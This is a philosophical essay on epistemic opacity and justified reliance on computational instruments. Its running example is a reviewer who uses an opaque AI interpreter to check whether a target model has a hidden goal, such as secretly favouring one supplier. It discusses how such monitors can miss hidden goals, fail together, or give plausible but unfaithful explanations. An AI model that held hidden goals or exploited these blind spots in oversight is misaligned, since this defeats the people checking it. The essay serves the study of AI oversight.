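# When it is justified to rely on the findings of computational instruments that no one can fully check

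## What makes a computational process opaque, and what it means to rely on one

A computational instrument is a computer system that people use to find something out, such as a climate simulation, a program that checks mathematical proofs, or an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Many of these instruments produce their findings through more steps than a person could follow in a lifetime. Since the early 1990s, philosophers of science have debated how this affects scientific knowledge, and in particular when a person may believe a finding without understanding how the machine produced it.

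The question now comes up in testing AI itself. Suppose a company wants to release a new AI model, and a reviewer has to judge whether the model has a hidden goal. The model consists of billions of numbers set by training, not by a programmer, and the reviewer cannot interpret them. So the company runs an AI interpreter, a second AI system that examines the behaviour or internals of the first (the target model) and reports what it computes or aims at. The interpreter reports no hidden goal, but it too consists of billions of numbers, and the reviewer can follow its workings no better than the target's.

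A goal here means a disposition to steer towards an outcome across varied situations. It does not require wishes or experiences. A chess program has the goal of checkmate because its moves change with the opponent's moves and still tend towards mate. A model would have a hidden goal if, for example, it favoured one supplier both when drafting purchase orders and when summarising product reviews, and its developers did not know. Because the definition includes situations nobody has tried yet, the claim that a model has no hidden goal is much stronger than the claim that it has not behaved badly so far, and reading more transcripts will not by itself establish it.

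### Humphreys's two definitions

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if there is at least one epistemically relevant element of the process that X does not know at t. ("Epistemic" means related to knowledge.) The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of these elements.

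The same process can be opaque in this sense to one person and clear to another. The blog essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* gives an example from the French Revolution, when large teams of human computers produced mathematical tables for the new decimal system. Each worker knew her own step but not necessarily the rest, while a master mathematician could, at least in principle, survey the whole process.

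An element of a process is epistemically relevant if it bears on whether the result is justified. A rounding rule may be relevant, for example, but the paint on the computer's case is not. Humphreys holds that what else is relevant depends on the kind of process. He notes that one reader of a mathematical proof needs a step that another finds too trivial to write down. He adds that philosophers have long disagreed about whether the user of a scientific instrument has to know anything about what happens between input and output.

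The phrase "given the nature of X" remains to be explained. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, says that ordinary opacity depends on an agent's state of knowledge, which can improve, while essential opacity depends on the agent's capacities, which he treats as fixed. It is less clear what sort of impossibility Humphreys means, and Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, consider the candidates. Logical impossibility is too strict, because a person could check every step of a vast computation without contradiction. Physical impossibility varies with the physical theory one adopts. They settle for a common-sense reading, on which the limits are those of a human being with finite time, space and mental capacity. On this reading, most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to all of us.

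### Counting the paths

Even a small program can have too many possible paths to test them all. If a program tests a condition at 100 points and goes one of two ways at each, every branch doubles the number of possible paths, so there are 2^100 of them, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A machine that tested a billion paths a second would need about 4 × 10^13 years to test them all, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

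Such a program need not be long. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, reckon on one two-way branch for every ten lines of code, which makes this a program of 1,000 lines. Almost all modern scientific software, they say, runs to more than 50,000. They assume a slower and more realistic rate of one test a second, and put the practical ceiling for testing every path at about 300 lines. (Their arithmetic slips here. A 300-line program has 2^30 paths, which is about a billion and not the hundred million they give, so their allowance of five to ten years runs out nearer 280 lines. Nothing in the argument depends on it.)

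In most of science, a researcher estimates an error rate from a modest sample. Symons and Horner deny that, for software in general, such a sample can replace testing every path, because branching breaks the assumptions of ordinary statistical inference, and because a sample large enough to reveal how errors spread over the paths would be impossibly large. They also don't think automated testing avoids the problem, since a program that tests another program has its own paths and also needs testing. An AI interpreter is a testing program in this sense, so the same regress applies directly to it.

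Symons and Horner's conclusion seems too strong in one respect. A user who tests software on cases drawn at random from those she will face can bound its failure rate without testing most of its paths. If 3,000 random cases produce no failure, she can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about one in a thousand. But she learns nothing from this about kinds of cases she never sampled. Symons and Horner grant something close to this when they allow that testers can sometimes certify software for the exact conditions of their tests. For example, nobody needs to know how an airbag controller behaves at over 300 miles an hour. By contrast, a single untested path in a pacemaker might set off a fatal heart rhythm, so its designers keep the number of paths very low. A hidden goal looks more like the pacemaker case, except that nobody can keep the number of paths low in a large neural network.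 The network's code may contain few branches, but a common type of unit passes on a positive signal and otherwise outputs zero. A hundred such units allow up to 2^100 patterns of on and off, and large networks have millions of units.

### Seeing the steps, checking them, understanding them

Humphreys's definition refers to "knowing" the elements of a process, which could mean several things. Durán and Formanek treat the process as a long argument for its result and divide knowing it into two conditions. A person may lack *access* to the steps, perhaps because the machine generates and discards them too fast, or may have access to all of them but be unable to *survey* them, that is, to check each one against the rules. A step counts as known if the person already understands the device that performs it, so someone who knows how an adding circuit works need not follow its electrons. Their final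 definition joins the two conditions with an "and", which implies that a process is opaque only when both fail, but their discussion makes clear that either failure is enough.

In the reviewer's case, a company can give her full access to the interpreter by storing every number the system computes to produce its verdict, but she could never finish checking that record. Publishing a model's internals therefore solves the problem of access without reducing the amount she would have to check.

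The philosopher Julian Newman has argued that better engineering could remove the opacity, since well-built software comes in modules that let people find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because a module works by hiding its details from the programmers who use it. Newman's point has some force for software that people write, but much less for a trained network, which has no modules that anyone designed to be read.

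In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) objects that this approach is too narrow and that Humphreys's original definition faces a dilemma. If the "elements" of a simulation are large chunks, such as the state of the model at each date, then scientists know plenty about them and the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. He thinks Durán and Formanek escape the dilemma, since nobody can check the whole process by hand, however it is divided. But then opacity is just a new name for a familiar task that modellers call verification, which is making sure that the computer has solved the equations correctly.

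Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation but may still not understand how the steps fit together. She knows that a variable passed 1 at a certain step, and she knows the values one step earlier, without seeing that the earlier values are the reason. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if something had been different. Beisbart takes both abilities to be part of understanding. On that basis, he defines a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise.

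Beisbart's main example is a British climate model that predicted that sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. According to Beisbart, *knowing* why the model gave that figure is not so hard. A scientist needs the starting conditions, the model's equations and some assurance that the computer solved them well enough. *Understanding* why is harder, because she would have to work out how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or which change would bring it down to 0.32 metres. She can run the program again with new settings, but a low-resolution version of this model took about four hours of processor time to simulate one month.

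Susan's second inability should worry the reviewer more than the first. Even if she could confirm every multiplication behind the verdict "no hidden goal", she would not know whether the interpreter would have returned the same verdict about a model with a hidden goal, which is most of what she wants to know.

Climate scientists can understand their model at the level of its equations, which people wrote to describe the atmosphere and the ocean. Nobody wrote equivalent equations for a trained neural network. Philosophers who work on deep learning therefore distinguish two dimensions of its opacity. We may not know *how* the network learned, meaning how training altered its numbers in response to data, or *what* it learned, meaning which features of the data drive its success. The first resembles the opacity of simulations, but the second has no real counterpart there, because whatever determines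 a simulation's result is already in the program.

The two dimensions are independent in that researchers can study one without the other. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked, during training, how much information each layer of a network carried about its input and about the right answer. They used arbitrary patterns of dots, so it did not matter what the data were about. In 2018, the physicist Spencer Chang and colleagues studied what a network was using without looking at how it had learned. The network could tell simulated traces of a hypothetical particle from background events, and they removed one physical quantity at a time from the data to see when it would fail. In one version of the physics, removing the information about mass was enough to destroy its ability. In another, the network kept some ability until they also removed a quantity related to the particles' angles.

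The experiment worked because the physicists had created the data and already had a list of quantities to remove. A reviewer looking for a goal that nobody has thought of does not have such a list.

This suggests that opacity is a matter of degree. San Pedro complains that the literature mostly treats it as a yes-or-no property, although nothing in Humphreys's definitions requires that. A process can become less opaque to a person as she learns, and it can be more opaque to one person than to another. Essential opacity is then a limit, set by a person's capacities, on how far she can reduce her ignorance. Beisbart's notion of opacity also allows degrees, and he would call something opaque without qualification only when it exceeds a standard set by the context. Neither San Pedro nor Beisbart supplies a unit of measurement. Still, the idea helps the reviewer, because she can work for partial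 insight into an interpreter, and perhaps use it, even if full transparency is out of reach.

### Whether the problem is new

Philosophers have also disagreed about whether computers raise any new problem here. Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, argue that simulations "raise few if any new philosophical problems". They point out that scientists have always studied stand-ins, such as mice in place of people or a scale model of a wing in a wind tunnel. In their view, it is for mathematicians to judge whether the computer's numbers are close enough to the true solution of the equations, while the question of whether the equations fit the world arises for every model, including those a person can solve on paper. They give the example of a jointed pendulum whose equations have no known exact solution, and argue that finding one would not change how the model relates to the world.

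Humphreys replies that having an exact solution would make an important difference, because it would remove the opacity. He argues more broadly that the theory of knowledge has nearly always been about human knowers, while science now contains non-human authorities that are better than people at parts of the work. People therefore have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, a problem he calls the anthropocentric predicament. He also dismisses arguments about what a computer could do "in principle", such as the suggestion that a future machine might calculate everything instantly, because he is concerned with what people can do in practice. Symons and Horner take a position between the two. They accept that most of the topics philosophers had raised about simulations were not unique to simulations, but they argue that the branching of software is new.

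Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* describes the exchange as short-lived, but the wider argument over what simulations are lasted much longer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026), philosophers spent most of a quarter of a century alternating between treating simulations as a kind of model and as a kind of experiment. Some now treat them as instruments, which moves the discussion towards engineering and calibration.

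Frigg and Reiss have the stronger argument that this type of question is old, but one of their concessions matters more here than whether the question is new. When a model that people can solve exactly disagrees with the data, they write, the fault must lie in its assumptions. When a simulation disagrees, the fault may lie in the assumptions or in the calculation, and when it agrees, two errors may have cancelled out. This is a version of the physicist Pierre Duhem's problem that a failed test doesn't show which of the assumptions behind it is wrong. Frigg and Reiss admit that it has no general solution. A reviewer who relies on an interpreter has the same problem. If the interpreter misses a goal, signs of the goal may have been absent from what it examined or present but misread, and the reviewer can't tell which from the verdict.

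### Justification, knowledge and reliance

The word "justified" has a fairly settled meaning in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. A person's belief is justified if it is reasonable for them to hold it, even if it turns out to be false. Knowledge also requires the belief to be true, and most philosophers add a further condition to exclude luck. Someone who reads the right time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago has a true and reasonable belief about the time, but doesn't know it. The reviewer would like knowledge, but she is responsible for having a justified belief, since she can be wrong without being at fault.

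Philosophers disagree about what justification depends on. Internalists say that it depends only on things the believer can become aware of by reflection, such as her reasons and evidence. Externalists say that it can also depend on facts she may know nothing about, such as whether her eyesight is good. The literature on algorithms uses these terms slightly differently. Durán calls a justification internal when it rests on what people can show about the workings of the algorithm, and he calls his own position externalist because it does not rest on this. The same evidence can therefore be internal in the first sense and external in the second. For example, a written record of an instrument's past successes is evidence a reviewer can have in mind, but it is outside the algorithm.

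Relying on a thing also differs from trusting a person. You rely on a rope when you act on the assumption that it will hold. When you trust a climbing partner, you also expect her to know that you depend on her and to take that seriously. If she lets go on purpose, she has betrayed you, not just failed you as a broken rope would. *Of Opaque Oracles* (2025) applies this distinction to AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. It argues that scientists can rely on AlphaFold2 without trusting it if someone has shown by experiment that it is reliable in the context at hand. They do have to trust the researchers who ran those tests. That seems right, and it means that a reviewer who no longer asks whether an AI interpreter is trustworthy still has to ask who tested it and on what.

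There are four main views of what would justify her in believing the verdict. According to the transparency view, believing a machine's output is justified only if the believer has some insight into how the machine produced it. According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that formed it tends to produce true beliefs. Computational reliabilism, Durán and Formanek's version for computers, also requires reasons to think that the process does so. According to the entitlement view, a person may accept a machine's finding by default, much as she accepts an expert's word, without first having evidence that the source is reliable. The fourth view requires a certificate, a record that comes with the finding and that a simple, separate program can check without relying on whatever produced it.

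## The view that justified belief needs insight into the process

The case for requiring insight usually begins with two imaginary people whose beliefs are almost always true but who have no reason to think so. The philosopher Laurence BonJour introduced one of them, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant named Norman, in 1980. Norman has never checked his power and has no evidence for or against the possibility of clairvoyance. One day he comes to believe that the US president is in New York. *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes him as having no vision of the president or the city, only the belief. BonJour thinks that the belief is not justified.

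Keith Lehrer introduced the thought experiment of Mr Truetemp in 1990. In the version given in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026), Truetemp goes into hospital for routine brain surgery. The surgeon attaches a very accurate thermometer to his scalp and puts a small computer in his brain, which turns each reading into a thought. Truetemp wakes up knowing nothing about the device. Later he has the thought that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and he believes it without checking.

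Both men get their beliefs from a reliable process, so simple process reliabilism implies that the beliefs are justified. If they are not, reliability is not enough for justification. BonJour argues that Norman is irrational whatever he thinks about his own powers. If he believes that he is clairvoyant, he believes it for no reason, and any belief he bases on it is irrational too. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, so he ought to dismiss the thought as a hunch. A reviewer who accepted an AI interpreter's verdict merely because it appeared on her screen would be in Norman's position, even if the interpreter were highly reliable.

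### How reliabilists answer

Alvin Goldman, who did most to develop process reliabilism, suggested in 1992 that people judge beliefs by consulting mental lists of processes they take to be reliable or unreliable. On this account, clairvoyance resembles the processes on the unreliable list, so we judge Norman's belief unjustified even though BonJour stipulates that his clairvoyance is reliable. The account explains our judgment without endorsing it. It is harder to apply to Truetemp, because few people's lists include implanted thermometers or AI interpreters.

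Jack Lyons holds that a belief not inferred from other beliefs is justified only if it comes from what he calls a primal system, a faculty such as sight that develops through learning and inborn constraints. A surgical implant is not a primal system, so beliefs that come directly from one are unjustified. Beddor tests this view on an imagined alien species that has evolved clairvoyance. One member is born without the power and acquires it an hour later from radioactive waste. On Lyons's view, her clairvoyant beliefs are unjustified, while those of her cousin, who developed the power normally, are justified. Beddor doubts that such an accident could matter so much.

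Goldman's earlier reply, from 1986, is more convincing. He says that Norman does have evidence against his belief, because if he had a clairvoyant power, he would surely have noticed that beliefs he couldn't account for kept turning out to be true. Beddor supports this with the case of a clairvoyant baby who believes that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has had no time to gather such evidence, and his belief seems much less objectionable than the adult Norman's. But reliabilists hoped to explain justification without using notions like evidence, and this reply requires them to explain how evidence can defeat a belief. Ghijsen, in *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016), finds the existing replies unsuccessful but also appeals to a kind of defeat.

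If Goldman is right, Norman could improve his position by testing his hunches. Suppose he writes down the next 200, checks them against the newspapers and finds them all correct. He then has a good reason to believe the next one, though he still has no idea how his clairvoyance works. So the thought experiments show, at most, that a person needs some reason to think her source reliable, not that she needs insight into how it works. Computational reliabilism already requires reasons of this kind. To show that insight is also needed, a defender of the transparency view would have to describe a source that has an excellent record but that we still ought not to believe.

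### A high score for the wrong reasons

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, offers such a source, adapted from a 2021 study of real classifiers by DeGrave and colleagues. A hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The images of infected patients come from one public collection and those of uninfected patients from another, and the model does extremely well on the test images. But the collections also differ in ways unrelated to the disease. Images in one tend to show more empty space above the patients' shoulders, and the model has learned to use this difference.

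The score could not reveal this because the test images differed in the same way, but inspection did. Tools that estimate which parts of an image contributed most to a particular output highlighted irrelevant regions, such as the space above the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues used results of this kind to construct new images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients. Performance was worse on these images.

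A reliabilist can reply that the hospital should have measured the model's success rate on its own patients rather than on two public collections. A trial in another hospital might have exposed the problem without anyone looking inside the model. This reply seems right about this model, so Vandenburgh asks us to imagine a version that is accurate in practice but still relies partly on the space above the shoulders. He thinks a correct diagnosis would then depend too much on how the patient happened to be positioned.

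He compares this to a well-known legal puzzle. A bus causes a crash, and the only evidence of who owns it is that the Blue Bus company runs 80 per cent of the city's buses. Anyone who blamed Blue Bus in such cases would be right about four times in five. But a court shouldn't punish the company on that basis, because the figure has no direct connection with this particular crash.

### Why a high score does not make a belief safe

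Vandenburgh uses the safety condition, which several philosophers have proposed as a requirement for knowledge, to explain what is missing. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Philosophers make this precise using possible worlds, which are ways things might have been. A person's belief is safe if it is true in every world very similar to the actual one where she still holds it by the same method. The belief of the person with the stopped clock is not safe, because a minute later she would have formed the same belief and been wrong.

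An accuracy score is an average over the cases in a test, whereas safety concerns the close alternatives to a single verdict. The two can come apart badly. Vandenburgh imagines a detector that can tell Covid patients from healthy ones but mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. To put made-up numbers on this, suppose that 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have Covid, 50 have SARS and 850 have neither, and that the detector makes no other mistakes. It is right about 950 patients, which is a score of 95 per cent. But it reports Covid 150 times and is wrong 50 times, so a third of its positive verdicts are false. On Vandenburgh's account even the correct ones are unsafe, since each of those patients could easily have been someone with SARS. Where SARS is very rare, the same detector can give safe verdicts. (A score that counted only positive verdicts would expose the problem, provided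 that the test included enough SARS patients.)

There is no agreed formula for the distance between worlds. Vandenburgh considers measuring it by comparing X-rays pixel by pixel, but rejects the idea. If a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, many pixels change but the world hardly does. A hacker could also make a healthy patient's X-ray identical to an infected patient's, even though the two worlds are far apart. People therefore have to judge informally what could easily have happened, which makes safety difficult to include in an audit.

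When the verdict is "no hidden goal", a belief can also be safe even though the interpreter behind it is worthless. Suppose an interpreter returned this verdict for every model. If hidden goals are so unlikely that no nearby world contains one, the reviewer's belief is still safe. She wants something closer to sensitivity, a condition that Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 and that Beddor sets beside safety. A belief is *sensitive* if the person would not have held it, using the same method, had it been false. The reviewer's belief is not sensitive, because the interpreter would have returned the same verdict for a model with a hidden goal.

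Both conditions concern knowledge, and Vandenburgh accepts that a reliable classifier can justify a belief. He reaches his stronger conclusion by adding that it is appropriate to believe something only when one knows it, which a reliabilist can deny. His example still matters for justification, because anyone who has heard of the X-ray model has a reason to doubt a high score taken alone, much as Norman has a reason to doubt his hunches. That person needs something to remove the doubt.

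Looking inside the model is one way to do that, but there are others. To find out whether a classifier recognises gulls by the water behind them, a researcher can put a warbler in front of the same water and see whether the output is still "gull". This test requires no insight into the network, but somebody has to suspect the water first. With the X-rays, researchers learned what to suspect from the highlighted regions.

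### What a reviewer could see

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of insight. *Functional* transparency means knowing the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. *Structural* transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run* transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including what hardware and data it used.

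A person can have any one of these kinds of insight without the others. Climate modellers, for example, often add kludges, local fixes that make a program work but have no basis in theory, so the finished program may no longer follow the algorithm its designers had in mind. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were supposed to calculate, but found errors in the code only when they compared the packages' results. When cosmic rays flip bits in the memory of a balloon-borne telescope, nobody can detect the change by reading the program.

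A reviewer of a trained model could have a good deal of run transparency, because the company can record the inputs, the hardware and every number that the network computes. Creel also counts knowledge of the training data as run transparency, and this knowledge can be revealing. In 2015, Google researchers generated pictures that a network strongly identified as a "dumbbell", and the pictures contained arms as well as weights. They guessed that the network had never been given a picture of a dumbbell without someone lifting it.

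She could have partial structural transparency, because engineers know what each unit of a network computes and how the units connect. But a map of a vast number of simple units would not be enough for her to work out how much each contributes to a result, or why the result is correct.

Functional transparency could concern either of two algorithms. People wrote the one that adjusts the network's numbers during training, and the reviewer can know it thoroughly. But in all but the smallest networks, Creel says, we do not know how the algorithm produced by training brings about its results. A hidden goal would be part of this learned algorithm, so the reviewer has the least access to the algorithm she most needs to understand, although a clue like the arms may still turn up in the records she does have.

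### Is this too much to ask, or the wrong thing?

Humphreys thinks the demand for transparency is unrealistic. In a 2004 book that Creel quotes, he wrote that for computational science "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency" and improve models by trial and error instead. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that, for some complex climate models, no method could provide the kind of transparency they had in mind. If justified belief required complete insight into the process, belief in much of modern science would be unjustified.

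Creel replies that partial insight is worth having, and that people should look for the kind that suits their task. This keeps the transparency view from being absurd, but it doesn't set a threshold for justified belief. One highlighted region was enough to cast doubt on the X-ray model, but it is much less clear how much a reviewer would have to see to be justified in *believing* a verdict. Neither Creel nor Vandenburgh gives a figure or a rule.

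Newman thinks better engineering could remove the opacity, and he would not settle for partial insight. In *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, he blames modellers for neglecting sound engineering practices. Kludges are a good example of this neglect. ("Technical debt" is a programmers' term for the extra work that builds up when they take shortcuts.) He also objects to treating computational models as authorities superior to people, which he thinks violates the principles of both science and engineering. But Creel points out that most modern code already comes in modules with defined inputs and outputs, and that people may still be unable to work out how the modules interact. Newman's remedy also applies only to software that people write, so a company could produce flawless training code and still end up with a network that had a hidden goal.

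The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that link uncertainty is often a greater obstacle than opacity to understanding the world through models. She uses the term for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to skin cancer, so a network that classifies moles can add to their understanding even though nobody can follow how it works. A network that supposedly detects sexual orientation from photographs of faces has much weaker support, and knowing how it works would not supply the missing evidence.

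Sullivan's point also applies to inspection. Doctors could see that the model relied on the space above the shoulders, but recognising this as a wrong reason required knowing that Covid affects the lungs. Researchers know far less about which patterns inside a network are associated with having a goal, so a reviewer could see the relevant pattern and not recognise it.

Another difficulty is that inspection tools can describe a system's behaviour with a formula the system doesn't use. LIME, a popular tool, takes a single output and fits a simple formula to the system's behaviour on similar inputs. For a diagnosis of flu, it might list sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue as the factors that mattered. Creel thinks such lists are useful, but notes that the diagnostic system never builds such a formula when it makes its decision.

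Vandenburgh shows with an arithmetic example that even an accurate explanation can mislead. Suppose a model has to report whether x is 0 or 1, and it receives both x and an irrelevant number y, also 0 or 1. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and reports 1 if z is greater than 0.5. If x is 0, z is 0, and if x is 1, z is 1 or 1.3, so the model is right whatever y is. Yet when both numbers are 1, a reasonable explanation of its output would mention y, and a reviewer might conclude that the model was relying on the wrong input. Vandenburgh infers that such explanations provide only defeasible evidence, which further evidence can override.

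An AI interpreter is also an explanation tool, and far more opaque than LIME, so the regress that Symons and Horner found in automated testing threatens the transparency view too. The X-ray researchers could avoid the regress because they did not have to trust the highlighting. It led to a prediction they could test, that the model would often misclassify healthy lungs shown with the wrong background. Similarly, if an interpreter reports that a model has a hidden goal of favouring one supplier, a reviewer can give the model purchasing decisions in which that supplier is plainly the worst choice and see whether the model still picks it. If the interpreter reports no hidden goal, she has no comparable prediction to test.

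### Whether explanations help people judge

An interpreter can also explain its verdict in plain English, which may seem an easy way to get some insight. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations written by an AI help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They recruited 320 people online, and each made 20 decisions about individuals in a public dataset. Half judged whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half judged whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw the individual's details and a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose accuracy ranged from about 67 to 76 per cent depending on the task and the prompt. A quarter of the participants saw no explanation. The others saw one written by GPT-4o in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.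 After every decision, participants learned the right answer.

The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.44, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large 44 per cent of the time). They did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), with those who read neutral explanations following it more often than those who saw only the prediction. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose by at least as much as reliance on right ones. Of the 80 people who saw only predictions, 24 did better than the AI, as did 25 of the 80 who read neutral explanations, 18 of those who read mildly persuasive ones and 19 of those who read extremely persuasive ones. These differences could easily be due to chance.

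The participants were not experts, and a professional reviewer might read more critically. A defender of the transparency view could also fairly object that the participants received no insight at all, since GPT-4o wrote a plausible case for its prediction, which need not describe how it reached that prediction. But the reviewer would still have to tell a true account from a merely plausible one, and she can't do that by reading alone. Omissions, such as a hidden goal that a report misses, may be especially hard to spot. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read deliberately flawed chains of reasoning, and omissions were the hardest errors for them to detect.

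People may do better when they have something to check. In a small study of 16 people for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked its sources. In 4 other cases, they looked at the sources and still agreed with the wrong answer. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, together with the documents behind them. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source of information, with or without an explanation and whether or not the AI was right. The reviewer's equivalent would be the transcripts and measurements on which the interpreter based its verdict. She could check a sample of them, although they would cover only the places where the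 interpreter had looked.

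## The view that a reliable process is enough

According to process reliabilism, a reviewer can be justified in believing an AI interpreter's verdict without knowing how the interpreter reached it. Goldman set out the theory in 1979 as an account of justified belief in general. Frise (2018) illustrates it with perception, which usually produces true beliefs, and guessing, which usually doesn't. Under the theory, people are therefore justified in believing what they see but not what they guess, and this was true even before anyone knew how the retina works.

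Skilled judgment can be just as hard to explain. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) retells a case from the philosopher Richard Feldman in which a novice and an expert bird-watcher both correctly believe that the bird on a branch is a pink-spotted flycatcher. Only the expert is justified, because the novice is guessing, yet the expert may be unable to say much more than that she knows her birds. Smart and colleagues think that a well-trained bird classifier is in the expert's position, and that people who rely on machine learning are generally already reliabilists, even if they don't know the term.

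A process can also be reliable in one environment and fail in another. Dragonflies find water by the way it polarises light, which works well except near pools of oil. Oil polarises light far more strongly than water does, so dragonflies land in it and get stuck. For the same reason, Smart and colleagues advise anyone who takes a reliabilist view of machine learning to keep checking that a model still fits the population it is used on.

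### Frequency and propensity

Goldman compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. You can expect another good cup tomorrow if today's came from a reliable machine, but not if an unreliable one made it by luck.

Philosophers understand reliability in two ways. On the frequency reading, a process is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces over the long run are true. On the propensity reading, which William Alston defended in 1995, it is reliable if it would usually give true results over an appropriate range of cases, whether or not those cases ever come up. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, prefers the propensity reading but thinks the choice makes no difference to his argument.

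The difference between past frequency and propensity matters to the reviewer. Suppose an interpreter has examined 20 models and been right about all of them. Its past frequency of success is 100 per cent, but an interpreter with only a 90 per cent chance of being right each time would do equally well about one time in eight (0.9^20 is about 0.12). An interpreter that nobody has used yet has no past frequency, though it may be excellent. The reviewer wants to know the propensity, and the record is evidence about it. She also has to decide which cases belong in the appropriate range, which philosophers call the problem of choosing a reference class.

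### Adding reasons to reliability

Durán and Formanek apply Goldman's theory to computer simulations with a formula they call computational reliabilism (CR). Under this formula, if a person believes a claim about a simulation's results at a given time as a result of that simulation, and the simulation is reliable, then the person is justified in believing the claim at that time. The claim can be as narrow as "the Arctic will get warmer" or as broad as "these results are accurate enough for their intended use".

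On its own, this formula would justify the beliefs of a user who had no more reason to trust her simulation than Norman had to trust his clairvoyance. It would also not explain why scientists spend so much effort checking simulations. Durán and Formanek therefore add a second step, based on what epistemologists call the JJ-principle, according to which a method gives justified beliefs only if the method is itself justified. The user may rely on the simulation without following its steps, but if she thinks a procedure for checking it is reliable, she has to give reasons for thinking so.

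They illustrate the need for a chain of reliable processes with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, a simulation of how neighbourhoods divide when people move according to who lives near them. Researchers use a random-number generator to set the starting positions. If its numbers aren't really random, the results may be worthless even if the rest of the program works perfectly.

This second step is sensible because people can give reasons for thinking that a particular test is good, even though nobody can give a reason for each of a billion additions. However, the requirement appears only in the discussion, not in the formula.

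The formula also uses "if", which allows for other ways of being justified. In his 2026 chapter, Durán writes "if and only if", which seems too strong. Someone who checks every line of a sum done by a faulty calculator is surely justified in believing the answer, unless we count her checking as part of the process.

### Where the reasons come from

Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability. The first is verification and validation. Verification includes checking the input data, the size of the rounding errors, and the program's solution of its equations. Validation involves comparing the results with measurements of the world and assessing whether the accuracy found there will extend to the conditions in which people intend to use the simulation.

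Another source is the history of successes and failures. Programmers keep techniques that have worked and drop those that haven't. Durán's later example of a failure is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, and its error messages were so cryptic that operators didn't know how to respond. A good history can also mislead people if they use a technique in a field where nobody has tried it.

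Expert knowledge is the weakest source of reliability, because experts can be idiosyncratic. They choose a simulation's assumptions and judge whether its results fall within a plausible range. Durán and Formanek accept that climate scientists have to depend more on expertise than on validation, because they have too little data to compare their results with. Durán and Formanek offer no way to measure how much reliability each source provides.

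The remaining source is robustness analysis, which checks whether different models give the same result. The models have to differ in structure, not just in a few settings, so that a shared result is unlikely to come from a simplification in one of them. Researchers then look for what the models have in common that produces the result.

Durán and Formanek's example is a study by the epidemiologist Marco Ajelli and colleagues, who compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, with a realistic network of contacts based on detailed population data. The other grouped people by their nearest airport and used travel data to move them between groups. It treated people within each group as mixing evenly, apart from differences of age. The two simulations placed the epidemic's peak at nearly the same time, but the share of the population infected was 5 to 10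 per cent larger in the second. The researchers attributed this difference to the assumption of even mixing.

The two models' agreement on the timing of the epidemic is good evidence that the date doesn't depend on how they represent contact between people, which was the main difference between them. But both models used exactly the same initial and boundary conditions, and if those were wrong, both could have given the same wrong date. Durán and Formanek therefore go further than the comparison allows when they conclude that the models' core structures correspond very well to the actual timing of the epidemic.

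A reviewer who gets a second opinion from another AI interpreter has the same problem. Suppose each interpreter misses one hidden goal in five. If their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only one in 25. If they miss the same goals, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data, together they will still miss one in five, and their agreement will be no more reliable than one interpreter's finding.

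### From simulations to machine learning

Durán extends the theory to machine learning by replacing the four sources with a longer, more open-ended list of reliability indicators. These are methods, measurements and practices that give reason to think a system is reliable, and he divides them into three types.

*Technical performance* covers matters such as accuracy, error rates, data handling and the choice of architecture. *Computer-based scientific practice* concerns whether the system uses established concepts and theories. *Social construction of reliability* covers how a scientific community debates the results, tries to replicate them and decides which errors it can tolerate. No indicator is decisive, and their importance varies with the context. Durán does not say how to weigh them when they conflict.

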